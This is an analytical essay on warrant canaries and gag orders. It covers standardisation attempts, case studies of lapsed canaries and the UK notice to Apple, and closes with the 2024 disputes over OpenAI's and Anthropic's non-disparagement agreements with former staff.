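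Readers now know what the company would have to withdraw and when to look for the next edition. The text does not explain what a missed deadline would mean, because most readers will understand and an explanation might weaken the company's position in court. A company with more confidence in the compelled-speech argument could include the explanation.

The correction has drawbacks. The sentence about earlier demands could keep the company from republishing the canary for years if a gag lasted that long. Because the company promises to announce changes in advance, it may also have to leave a typing error in place for three months.

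### Attempts at a common format

Every publisher words its canary differently, which makes automatic monitoring difficult. CanaryTail was an attempt to fix this with a file that software could read. Its trial program, CanaryTail (2021), produced a signed file containing an expiry date (30 days ahead by default), a recent Bitcoin block identifier, and a set of short codes. Each code stood for something that had not happened, such as a warrant, a subpoena, a raid, a gag order or blackmail. If one of these happened, the operator would issue a new file without the corresponding code.

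The Dutch foundation NLnet awarded the project a grant, starting in December 2021, to standardise and automate canaries. The work did not go ahead as planned. NLnet's *Canarytail* attributes this only to "circumstances", and NLnet keeps the page up in the hope that someone else will take on the idea.

A company canary that uses standardized codes presents a legal difficulty. To remove the warrant code after a warrant arrives, the operator has to type a command and sign a new file, and the published standard states what the missing code means. A court could easily treat this as disclosing the warrant. Letting the whole file expire would be safer, but readers would lose the detail that the codes provide.

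*ERC-801* (ligi, 2017) is a simpler proposal that doesn't use the codes. It describes a small program on the Ethereum blockchain that reports whether somebody has renewed the canary on time. Other programs could use that report to raise an alarm or settle an insurance contract. The proposal is now marked "stagnant".

### Project Nimbus and private signals

In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported a much more direct way around gag orders. Google and Amazon had signed the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The reporters obtained leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, under which the companies allegedly had to send Israel a coded payment whenever they gave its data to a foreign authority and were barred from saying so.

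The amount reportedly identified the country by its telephone code. Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) gives the examples of 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 4,500 for Denmark (+45). If a gag prevented the company from even hinting at the country, it was to pay 100,000 shekels. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal orders*, summarising The Guardian's account, says that Microsoft also bid for the contract and lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms.

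Google called the accusations false and the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". It added that a request for proposals does not reflect a final contract. Amazon said that it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations. Neither company mentioned the payments in its statement. +972's report, which The Wire republished as *No restrictions and a secret wink*, lists a finalised version of the contract among the leaked documents, which is hard to reconcile with Google's point about draft terms. But a clause in a contract would not show that either company made such a payment.

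The alleged arrangement differs from a canary in ways that matter legally. A canary is public, and its lapse does not reveal whose data the government wanted. The payment would go privately to the customer whose data an authority had obtained, and would usually identify the country. The company would also have to take a new action, making the payment, after the order arrived. A company that lets its canary lapse can argue that its only alternative was to lie, but a company could withhold the payment without saying anything false. The company might object that Israel would take the absence of a payment to mean that nothing had happened, but if a court accepted that argument, any company could escape a gag order by signing a contract beforehand.

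A canary also lapses if its publisher is careless or goes out of business, which gives readers a false alarm. The payment signal can instead miss a real request, because if a company decided to obey the gag and not pay, Israel would receive nothing, just as it would if no authority had asked for its data.

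## Judging a missing or changed canary: the record so far

Canary Watch, the website that EFF and its partners ran from 2015 to 2016, is the one systematic attempt to track canaries. It began with 11 canaries and had 50 within four months and almost 70 by the end, with requests to add dozens more. EFF reported in a closing post in May 2016 that publishers often updated their canaries days or weeks late, or not at all. Some made small changes to the wording or grammar, which left readers guessing whether the edit meant anything. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with the websites that hosted them.

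EFF wrote that all this caused "numerous false alarms", but it did not publish a count, so its work does not show how often a changed canary means a secret order. A count would have been hard to produce. A canary's return suggested an innocent cause, but trackers could not confirm a true alarm while a gag lasted.

The partners said they closed the site because it had met its goals, not because of a court order or government request. The work had also become difficult to automate because almost every canary had its own format, from PDFs and images to website banners, and its own schedule, from daily to yearly. A few publishers had posted a canary once and never updated it. EFF now expected internet users in general to watch for changes, and cited how quickly the news about Reddit had spread. Within six weeks, it emerged that another well-known canary had disappeared on an unknown date and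 that hardly anyone had noticed.

### Apple, Pinterest and Reddit

When Apple stated in November 2013 that it had never received a Section 215 order, EFF told readers it would be "safe" to assume an order had arrived if that statement was missing from the next report. The statement was missing from the next two reports, and in September 2014 the technology site GigaOm noticed the omission and suggested that Apple had received such an order.

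Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, then pointed to a different sentence in the newer reports: "To date, Apple has not received any orders for bulk data." Bulk collection rested on Section 215, so Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014) said Apple had probably still received no Section 215 order. But one Techdirt reader noticed that a Section 215 order for a few customers' records would have made the old sentence false and left the new one true.

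Both 9to5Mac and MTLR's *Apple's Canary Fails to Chirp* raised an innocent explanation, that Apple might have reworded its report to fit the January 2014 reporting rules, which came two months after its first report. Techdirt suggested that the Justice Department might have pressed Apple to drop the original wording even though no order had arrived. Nobody has publicly settled the matter, though the new rules seem the most likely cause.

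GigaOm's report also wrongly treated Section 215 as the basis for PRISM, the programme under which the government obtained the content of messages from large technology companies. emptywheel's *About Apple's Dead Warrant Canary* corrected this, noting that the leaked PRISM slides gave October 2012 as the date Apple began to comply. A reader who relied on GigaOm could have taken the missing sentence as a sign that Apple had just joined PRISM, although it had joined two years earlier.

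Pinterest's change is harder to explain away. Its quarterly reports had listed "0" national security demands since July 2013. In 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports and began giving the figure as "0–249", one of the official reporting bands. EFF saw a "strong implication" that Pinterest had received a demand, because otherwise it could have kept reporting zero. The change is good evidence of a demand but not proof, because the bands became law that year and a cautious lawyer might have adopted the official format even if Pinterest had received none.

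Reddit's canary, which Just Security called "legally experimental", was dated 29 January 2015. The next year's report described other kinds of legal demand, but Reddit, unlike Apple, did not replace the canary with a similar sentence. Schneier opened his post on the subject by stating as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter. This was an inference, though he was probably right that some secret demand had arrived. His post was dated 1 April, and some of his readers suspected a joke until one of them traced the story to the day before.

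### Four publishers that gave an explanation

Silent Circle, which made encrypted phones and messaging software, had a canary that disappeared unnoticed. In July 2016 a reader told the news site TechCrunch that the page no longer existed. The company's general counsel, Matt Neiderman, replied that Silent Circle had dropped the canary "some time ago" as part of its move towards business software. In his statement, which Sophos (2016) quoted in full, he wrote "We have not received a warrant for user data" and called the removal a business decision unconnected with "any warrant for user data which we have not received".

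The second sentence drew heavy criticism. One critic quoted in The Register's *'Double speak' squawk users as Silent Circle kills warrant canary* (2016) objected that it "doesn't rule out warrants they have received". This reading is strained, because the first sentence rules them out. The more serious gap is that Neiderman did not mention national security letters, which are not warrants.

Andy Yen, a co-founder of the email service ProtonMail, found Silent Circle's denial unbelievable. ProtonMail had received about 30 warrants, more than ten of them in the latest quarter. But ProtonMail stores its customers' email, whereas Silent Circle had shut down its own email service because it expected the government to demand the data. Investigators had much less to ask Silent Circle for, so Yen's figures are a poor guide to how many warrants it would have received.

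Readers could not tell when the canary was removed. Canary Watch had last checked the page on 17 February, and according to The Register, an Internet Archive copy from 4 March still showed the canary. It could have been removed at any time in the next four months, so readers could not check whether the removal coincided with the change in the company's business.

Riseup's case is the best documented because Riseup eventually explained what had happened. The Seattle collective, which provides email and mailing lists to activists, had roughly 150,000 email users at the time. It had promised to renew its canary "approximately once per quarter", but by mid-November 2016 users were asking why it had not done so since 16 August. On 21 November Riseup tweeted that it had "no plans on pulling the plug", with a screenshot of its promise to shut down rather than submit to government surveillance. Many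 users read this as a coded message, and some concluded that Riseup had received a secret national security order or that the authorities had taken control of its servers.

A member of the Riseup collective spoke to The Intercept (2016) on about 29 November, after a delay that he blamed on lawyers being away for Thanksgiving. He said Riseup had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other national security order, from any country. He did not comment when the reporter asked about requests for user data of any kind since 16 August. The Intercept also found that Riseup had published ten updates at intervals of two to more than four months, so by that record the canary was not yet overdue.

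Riseup (2017) disclosed in February of that year that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants after exhausting its legal options. One concerned the contact address of a gang that extorted money by taking websites offline, and the other concerned an account used for ransomware. A gag order had prevented Riseup from revealing the warrants or renewing its canary.

People were therefore right to raise the alarm, but most of them misunderstood the cause. They feared a threat to activists, when the authorities had been pursuing two extortion cases. A careful reader could have come close to the truth in November, because the spokesman had denied one class of demand and declined to discuss the rest, which pointed to an ordinary criminal order under seal.

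Riseup blamed the wording of its old canary, which was so broad that "any one of a number of minor things" could make it lapse. When it did, users feared that something major had happened. The replacement covers only events that could compromise users' security, and leaves out gag orders, FISA orders and national security letters. This should cause fewer scares, but the canary would probably stay up if the same two warrants arrived today.

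When SpiderOak replaced its canary with a count of official requests in August 2018, Schneier at first thought the canary had signaled a secret government demand. He reasoned that a company making a planned change would have explained it. SpiderOak then did explain it, and Schneier revised his post to say that the company had either received a national security letter or misunderstood how canaries work, and that no one knew which.

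In the comments below, a SpiderOak employee, Adam Tervort, insisted that the canary was still in place. Another commenter pointed out that he had not denied receiving a letter. Tervort replied a quarter of an hour later that SpiderOak had received no national security letter, warrant or subpoena. Not everyone was satisfied, since a gag order might have prevented the company from telling him. One reader had also noticed that the final signed canary had no date or news headline, so the signers could have prepared it at any time in the previous six months.

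The evidence against an order is stronger, and SpiderOak most likely handled an ordinary change badly. As a user of the service argued in the same discussion, a company that wanted to signal an order only had to miss its next deadline. SpiderOak instead published a new report listing zero warrants, subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. Some readers dismissed the zeros because the government could have dictated them, but the same objection applies to the canary.

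In February 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the Ethereum blockchain, deleted the canary from the foot of its website. In a public note attached to the code change, it explained that a state authority had made a "voluntary enquiry" and required confidentiality, but it did not name the authority or the subject of the enquiry. The foundation disclosed much more than publishers who rely on silence, perhaps because it saw a voluntary enquiry as less dangerous to mention than a court order.

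| Publisher | What changed | What readers suspected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | One sentence missing, a similar one present | A Section 215 order | Never resolved; probably a false alarm |
| Pinterest, 2015 | "0" became "0–249" | A first national security demand | Never resolved; probably true |
| Reddit, 2016 | Sentence missing from the new report | A national security letter | Never resolved; probably true |
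| Silent Circle, 2016 | Page gone | A secret warrant | Never resolved; company denied it |
| Riseup, 2016–17 | Update missing | A national security order or seized servers | Confirmed, but the cause was two criminal warrants |
| SpiderOak, 2018 | Canary replaced by a report | A national security letter | Never resolved; probably a false alarm |
| Ethereum Foundation, 2024 | Canary deleted, with a note | A confidential enquiry | Confirmed by the foundation's own note |

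Publishers confirmed two of the seven alarms, and nobody has proved any of the seven false. This does not show that false alarms are rare, because these cases became famous for looking suspicious, while most of the lapses that Canary Watch recorded attracted little attention. It is also much easier to prove an alarm true than to prove it false. If a gag ends, the publisher can produce the order, but a company that never received an order can only deny receiving one.

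Readers gave those denials too little credit. A gagged company can decline to comment, as Riseup did, so it has little reason to risk its reputation on a lie that may come out when the gag ends. Riseup's denial was consistent with everything it disclosed later. A specific denial from someone who sees the company's legal demands should carry considerable weight, but only for the kinds of demand it names.

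### Apple, Meta and Google in Britain

In 2025 people tried to draw conclusions from the silence of companies that had never published a canary about British orders. On 7 February the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the United Kingdom. This optional feature extends end-to-end encryption to ten more kinds of iCloud data, including backups, photos and notes, so Apple does not hold the keys and cannot hand over readable copies.

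Apple told customers that it was "deeply disappointed" and had never built a backdoor. It gave no reason for the withdrawal and did not mention any order. When members of Congress asked, Apple replied that if it had received a notice, British law would bar it from telling them.

Five of them wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance, on 13 March. In their letter (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025), they treated the withdrawal itself as confirmation, since Apple would presumably not have dropped a security feature unless it felt compelled to. They also revealed that Google had recently told Wyden's staff almost the same thing as Apple, that if it had received a notice, it would be prohibited from disclosing it.

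British law lets a company that has not received a notice say so, and observers quickly drew a conclusion from the fact that Google had not said so. The German technology site heise demonstrated the rule in *Even Google cannot deny the British surveillance order*, whose author announced that he had not received a notice and could say so only for as long as that remained true. Pixel Envy's blog post *Google Has Also Probably Received a U.K. Backdoor Demand* argued that Google could have simply said "no" if it had received nothing, and that because it had not, it had probably received a demand.

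Meta's answer made Google look worse. On 17 March, Meta told Wyden's office that it had not received "an order to backdoor our encrypted services, like that reported about Apple". Wyden (2025) described all three answers in a 28 July letter to Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence. He called Meta's an "unequivocal denial". He also stressed that Google's default encryption of Android backups protects billions of people, while few Apple customers had turned on the feature that Apple withdrew.

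The letter alarmed Jim Killock, who runs the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group. He called Google's refusal to answer "extremely worrying" in Computer Weekly's *Senator warns of new UK surveillance risks to US citizens*. By nine o'clock that evening, Computer Weekly had added that Google had told the Washington Post the British government had never asked it for special access to users' private messages and data. Thubron reported in *Google says it never received a UK demand for encryption backdoor* that a Google spokesman, Karl Ryan, then told TechCrunch, "We haven't received a technical capabilities notice". Open Rights Group had to revise the headline and text of its press release, *Senator calls for US to pressure UK over Attacks on Encryption* (2025).

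Outsiders cannot verify Google's denial, but it was specific and Google did not have to make it. Readers can reasonably treat the episode as a false alarm that lasted more than four months.

The legal premise of the argument about Google was sound, but the argument also depended on a weaker assumption, that a company free to say "no" would say it. Large companies often have good reasons not to. If a company answers this year, it creates a canary by accident, because refusing to answer next year will look like a confession. A company can avoid this by always giving the same non-answer, as governments do when they "neither confirm nor deny" a secret. Google had no history of answering such questions about Britain, so its silence was not unusual. It gave a direct answer only when the suspicion reached the front pages and the non-answer became more damaging than the precedent.

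Meta's denial should not have changed this judgment much. It showed that a company could answer, which was already clear from the statute, and it was evidence of Meta's policy, not Google's. It was also narrower than Wyden suggested. Meta denied receiving an order to build a backdoor, but it could still have received a notice requiring something else.

The inference about Apple was correct, but official confirmation came only in November 2026, and the government opposed it at every stage. According to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the case, the government first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. The tribunal refused and named the parties in April 2025. In August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September.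 Apple's first claim ended after what the judges called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

At a hearing that September, the Home Secretary's side argued that confirming a notice would damage national security, and its witness stated that officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" one. But The Times had reported confirmation by "Home Office sources", and the Financial Times had quoted senior officials. The government said it had investigated the leaks and found no source, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the government gave no detail. As *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains, the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, and found that official confirmation would tell hostile actors little they did not already know.

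On 19 November the tribunal said openly that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reported that a government spokesperson then said publicly that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal will not consider whether it is lawful until the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection two days after the ruling.

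Apple and Google had given Congress practically the same sentence, but only Apple was concealing a notice, so the wording was useless as evidence. Readers were right about Apple because, unlike with Google, they had leaks from officials, a court case and, above all, the withdrawal of a product, which harmed Apple and made little commercial sense without an order.

### Before treating a change as an alarm

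These cases suggest several checks, most of which take a few minutes:

- Look for the canary elsewhere on the publisher's site, and use the Internet Archive to find the last edition and narrow down when it disappeared.
- Compare any delay with the publisher's past record as well as its promise. A delay within the usual range is weak evidence, but it is not an all-clear: Riseup's canary was still within its usual range when the gag was already in force.
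- Read the entire new report for a substitute sentence. If there is one, work out what kind of demand would make the old sentence false and leave the new one true.
- Find out whether reporting rules, the company's business or its legal staff changed in the same period.
- Ask the publisher about each kind of demand separately, and note which ones it denies and which it will not discuss. An answer from the general counsel is worth more than one from an engineer, who may not know.
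- If the evidence is only a refusal to answer, check whether the company has ever answered that question. If it has not, the refusal means very little.
- Look for actions that would be costly or strange without an order, such as withdrawing a popular feature.

A reader who is still unsure after doing all this can reasonably wait. Google issued its denial within a day of Wyden's July letter, and the Riseup spokesman gave his partial answer about a week after the rumours spread. Publishing a suspicion too early can also leave some readers misinformed, since Open Rights Group could correct its press release but not reach everyone who had read the original.

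Schneier raised a more basic objection after Reddit's canary disappeared. If the alarm is true, he wrote, "now what?" He could not think of anything useful to do. A national security letter may concern one user or millions, and outsiders do not know which, whether the company is fighting the order, or how long the secrecy will last.

Some of Schneier's readers replied that they would still prefer to know, and that a prominent case could help campaigners challenge gag orders in court. These are reasonable political arguments for canaries, but they do not help a user decide whether to close an account. Riseup's experience supports Schneier, because activists who left in November 2016 were reacting to two warrants that had nothing to do with them.

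Leaving a service after its canary lapses may also be too late, because the order has already arrived and may cover everything the company has stored by then. Moving to another service protects only what the user would have sent later. Anyone with files sensitive enough to justify moving would do better to encrypt them before uploading them anywhere, as one of Schneier's readers advised SpiderOak's customers. That advice applies equally while the canary is still in place.

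## Collecting statements from former staff: the OpenAI and Anthropic disputes

The journalist Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024, and outsiders then tried to work out which of several hundred former employees it still bound. Readers of a company canary, by contrast, usually have to guess at a document that stays secret for years.

### What the exit agreement required

OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees two documents. The first, a letter confirming the resignation, told anyone with vested equity (a stake in the company they had already earned) to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose that equity. The second was the release itself, which became void if the employee did not sign within seven days. Equity often made up most of what OpenAI's staff expected to earn, and some stood to lose millions of dollars.

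In a general release, a departing employee normally gives up the right to sue over their employment. In this one, the employee also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated" to harm its reputation. The ban also protected the company's officers, directors, employees and shareholders. It had no exception for true statements and no end date, and OpenAI made no similar promise in return.

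Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could share them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but would be liable if any of those people disclosed them. Read literally, the clause covered the agreement's terms and not its existence, so a former employee could perhaps have said that they had signed exit papers, but not that the papers barred them from criticising the company, because that was one of the terms.

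An employee who broke the agreement would owe OpenAI all resulting damages, with no upper limit. If OpenAI proved the breach, it could also take back the employee's vested equity and recover its legal fees. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a court. In exchange, the employee kept the vested equity they had already earned, which is one reason lawyers doubted that the agreement was enforceable.

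The agreement still let employees give information to government agencies, obey court orders and exercise labour rights that the law does not let anyone waive. It therefore mainly limited what they could tell journalists, other researchers and the public.

### From Kokotajlo's refusal to the releases

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. He announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024 but did not mention the exit agreement. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, reports that he confirmed in a comment on 11 May that he had refused to sign it because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality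 agreement he had signed on joining, so he could not reveal what he had learned inside the company.

Someone who had signed could not have told this story without breaking the agreement. Kokotajlo was the one who described the choice in public, but several other former employees later said that they had not signed either, or that OpenAI had never asked them to. A blogger quoted by AIWI therefore went too far in concluding that nobody had known about the terms because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed.

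Piper's first report appeared in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it.

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made that hard to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary, the leaked documents showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers putting former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated April 2023, for the company that held the equity. Several passages in them let OpenAI cancel a former employee's holdings or block their sale.

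The leaked emails also showed how OpenAI had pressured employees to sign. When one employee asked for an extra week to get legal advice, a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which people can sell their shares in a private company for cash. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it, a restriction that Altman's promise not to cancel anyone's equity did not cover.

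OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It began messaging former employees on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed that it was releasing a majority of past employees. A majority could mean anything from just over half to almost all, and anyone left out still had to keep the terms secret.

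### Compiling the list

Adam Scholl and a co-author published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* about a week later. Starting with data from AI Watch, a website that tracks people working on AI safety, they compiled a spreadsheet of former OpenAI staff and their current employers. They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. They invited anyone who was not bound by one to comment under the post or send an email, and promised to update that person's entry.

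They also named five people who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, because they thought it would be hard to trust an evaluator or regulator who had promised not to criticise a leading AI company. They did not claim to know that any of the five had signed such an agreement, but asked those not bound by one to say so. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Bilva Chandra advised on AI policy at NIST, the American standards agency. Charlotte Stix was head of governance at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic.

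At the time, five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the terms. The paper also counts seven who said they were not subject to the terms. Even if the two groups don't overlap, that makes 12 people out of more than 500, or about 2%.

The replies soon exposed mistakes in the list of names. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service all said they had never signed the agreement. Beth Barnes of METR said OpenAI had recently released her from it. The authors removed all four. At least nine people had been on the list at some point, and a third of them had never signed.

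These errors arose because the authors knew who had worked at OpenAI but not who had signed. One former employee said they had left before any of their equity vested, so OpenAI had nothing to threaten them with. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were not bound either, because they had refused to sign or because OpenAI had not asked. The authors also assumed that former board members might have received similar agreements. They listed Helen Toner as possibly bound, while Holden Karnofsky confirmed that he had not signed. Writing to everyone privately before publishing names could have prevented some of these mistakes, although people who were still bound could not have replied safely.

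Irving's case also shows why an explicit statement is useful. He had criticised OpenAI on Twitter during the crisis of November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed Altman. One commenter thought this showed that he was free to speak. Another replied that he might be bound and testing how much he could safely say, in which case readers would hear only part of what he thought. Irving settled the matter by reporting that he had not signed.

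### Hilton's objection

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements until recently, thought the post exaggerated what they prohibited. The post said that signatories could not take any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, which would presumably include supporting a good deal of regulation. This claim was based on a sentence in which the employee promises not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers, investors and others. Hilton read the sentence as a ban on stealing the company's business relationships. The authors replied that "interference" usually has a broad meaning in contracts. On 1 June they added a note describing his objection and admitting that they were not confident he was wrong.

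The text favours Hilton. The sentence protects particular relationships, not the company's value, and an official who drafts an expensive regulation is not obviously interfering with OpenAI's investors. But an evaluator would still have had to worry about the sentence on disparagement. One commenter asked whether it might apply to the first author of an evaluation especially critical of OpenAI. The author could answer that they published the results to inform people, not to harm anyone's reputation, but they might have to convince an arbitrator of this with their own equity at stake.

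Hilton also doubted that the clause had made much difference to the people named. He argued that officials and evaluators usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway, for fear of seeming partisan, and that several of the posts required their holders to give up any equity. He later admitted that he had overstated this. He called OpenAI's conduct "highly inappropriate" and accepted that an agreement did more damage when a more prominent and credible person had signed it.

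The two sides could not settle how much the clause had mattered, because an official silenced by a contract looks the same as one who has no complaint. Another commenter suggested the kind of case that might count as real evidence, but nobody produced one. In such a case, someone in a position of trust would have said something bland about OpenAI, and it would later emerge that they had known of something bad but had not mentioned it because of the non-disparagement clause rather than ordinary confidentiality.

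### Emails that released people from different things

Former employees who compared their emails found that OpenAI had not sent everyone the same wording.

| Who reported it | What OpenAI wrote | What remained in force |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee quoting the emails | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Formally, the whole agreement |
| A former employee from 2017 | It was releasing them from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Everything else, including secrecy |
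| Beth Barnes | It would release her from the same two provisions, and did not intend to enforce them in other documents | Everything else, including secrecy |

The first version covers more but is a weaker commitment, because a company can change its intentions. The second actually releases the former employee who received it, but from only two provisions, so that person asked OpenAI for permission before announcing it.

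This former employee wondered whether they had been unusually pedantic, but the agreement justifies their caution. Under its terms, waiving one provision did not waive any other unless OpenAI expressly said so. An email that mentioned only non-disparagement and non-solicitation therefore left the duty of secrecy intact. The former employee had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit and had no equity to give, and later realised that people who left after 2019 had received different emails. But anyone who received the narrower version and read it carefully had a reason to say nothing, even though they were free to criticise OpenAI.

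Barnes also noticed that the agreement could be changed only in a document both parties had signed. An email from human resources did not meet that requirement, and she did not know the legal status of the one she had received.

### Whether the release was general

The list cited the small number of people who had confirmed being released as a sign that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Piper joined the discussion to disagree. Before the releases, she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had since told her the same. She had heard from nobody whom OpenAI had left out, apart from the exceptions it had announced and some people who signed before 2019. Those earlier signers did not always get an email, but in every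 case she knew of, they could get a release by asking.

Her evidence is better than the count of public statements. She knew her first sources before OpenAI released anyone, so she had not chosen them for the outcome. She also reported that the overwhelming majority of people who got the email had made no immediate public comment, which explains why a general release produced only five announcements. Hilton suggested several reasons for their silence. Some worried about legal loose ends or other forms of retaliation, and others were still deciding what to say. Most either did not want to be publicly associated with a controversy or did not think their own position mattered much because they had no wish to disparage their old employer.

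The authors accepted that ordinary former employees might stay silent for such reasons. They were still surprised that people in policy and evaluation jobs had not spoken up, because they thought an active non-disparagement agreement disqualified someone from most of those jobs. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone the authors named from any non-disparagement agreements they had signed.

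Jack Clark may be an exception, because OpenAI did not release people from mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage them. Piper believed that the people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it, and Hilton made a similar guess. Ordinary staff rarely have the bargaining power to get a mutual agreement, so those still in force probably bind some of OpenAI's best-informed and most prominent former employees. The secrecy clause may also prevent them from confirming that they are bound.

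### What held Barnes back

Barnes had signed the release when she left OpenAI, and her comment is the fullest account of how much it affected a signatory's behaviour. She wrote that, as far as she could remember, fear of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She did not think it had ever occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. By the time of the dispute, she had sold her equity to reduce any conflict of interest with METR's work.

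She had also assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI might sue her for saying something true. The agreement probably did affect her, but mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

Even so, Barnes said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a small circle. In her experience, the most important reason was confidentiality, followed by the informal power of the AI companies. A company might become less willing to collaborate on research, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. She also said that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

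If Barnes is right, OpenAI's releases removed one of the weaker restraints on criticism. But hers is only one account, and she was in an unusual position. She ran research at an organisation that depended on access to AI companies, so their informal power would matter especially to her, and she no longer held equity that OpenAI could threaten. Kokotajlo, by contrast, took the clause seriously enough to risk most of his family's wealth to avoid it.

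Barnes favoured Christiano's idea for addressing confidentiality more directly. A company would mark some of its public commitments, such as a promise to pause development at a particular level of risk, and its employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. A former employee's canary cannot qualify or contradict a commitment in this way, because it concerns only what the former employee is allowed to say.

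### Anthropic's concealed agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to sign a similar agreement, which required the employee never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

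One reader asked whether anyone from Anthropic would deny being under such an agreement. A former employee who had left in June 2023 replied that he was not. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo could truthfully have said the same of OpenAI, because he had refused to sign. The former employee added that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement or any incentive to sign one. Current employees also said they were not bound, but this was weaker evidence because OpenAI had presented its agreement only when people left, so its current staff could have given the same answer without knowing the agreement existed.

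Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in early July that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing these terms since 1 June, he said, because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

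Habryka called that last remark a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen expressly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 and now worked at Google DeepMind, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement and that it had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. He thought McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was saying only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement, not denying that it had ever offered them.

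A month earlier, on 4 June, Nanda and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to AIWI, the open letter's first demand was that AI companies stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism. Nanda was under such an agreement and was not allowed to mention it.

Anthropic made a limited concession in McCandlish's first comment. Former staff could now disclose that they had signed, and the company would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised concerns about safety. He did not say that they could criticise Anthropic on other subjects, such as its treatment of employees or its business dealings. A commenter asked whether the company would still enforce the clause in those cases, and got no clear answer. Anthropic later released Nanda from his whole agreement, but he said that its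 position on other people remained unclear. Anthropic also said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

Both companies had made people conceal a promise not to criticise them, but the pressure to sign was very different. By McCandlish's account, an Anthropic employee who refused would have lost only additional money. One commenter had received severance templates for his own start-up from a large investor's staff and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Nanda himself did not think Anthropic had acted very badly. But Anthropic can be criticised for its timing, because it began changing its contracts two weeks after Piper's first report on OpenAI and did not tell the public until Habryka's post forced it to.

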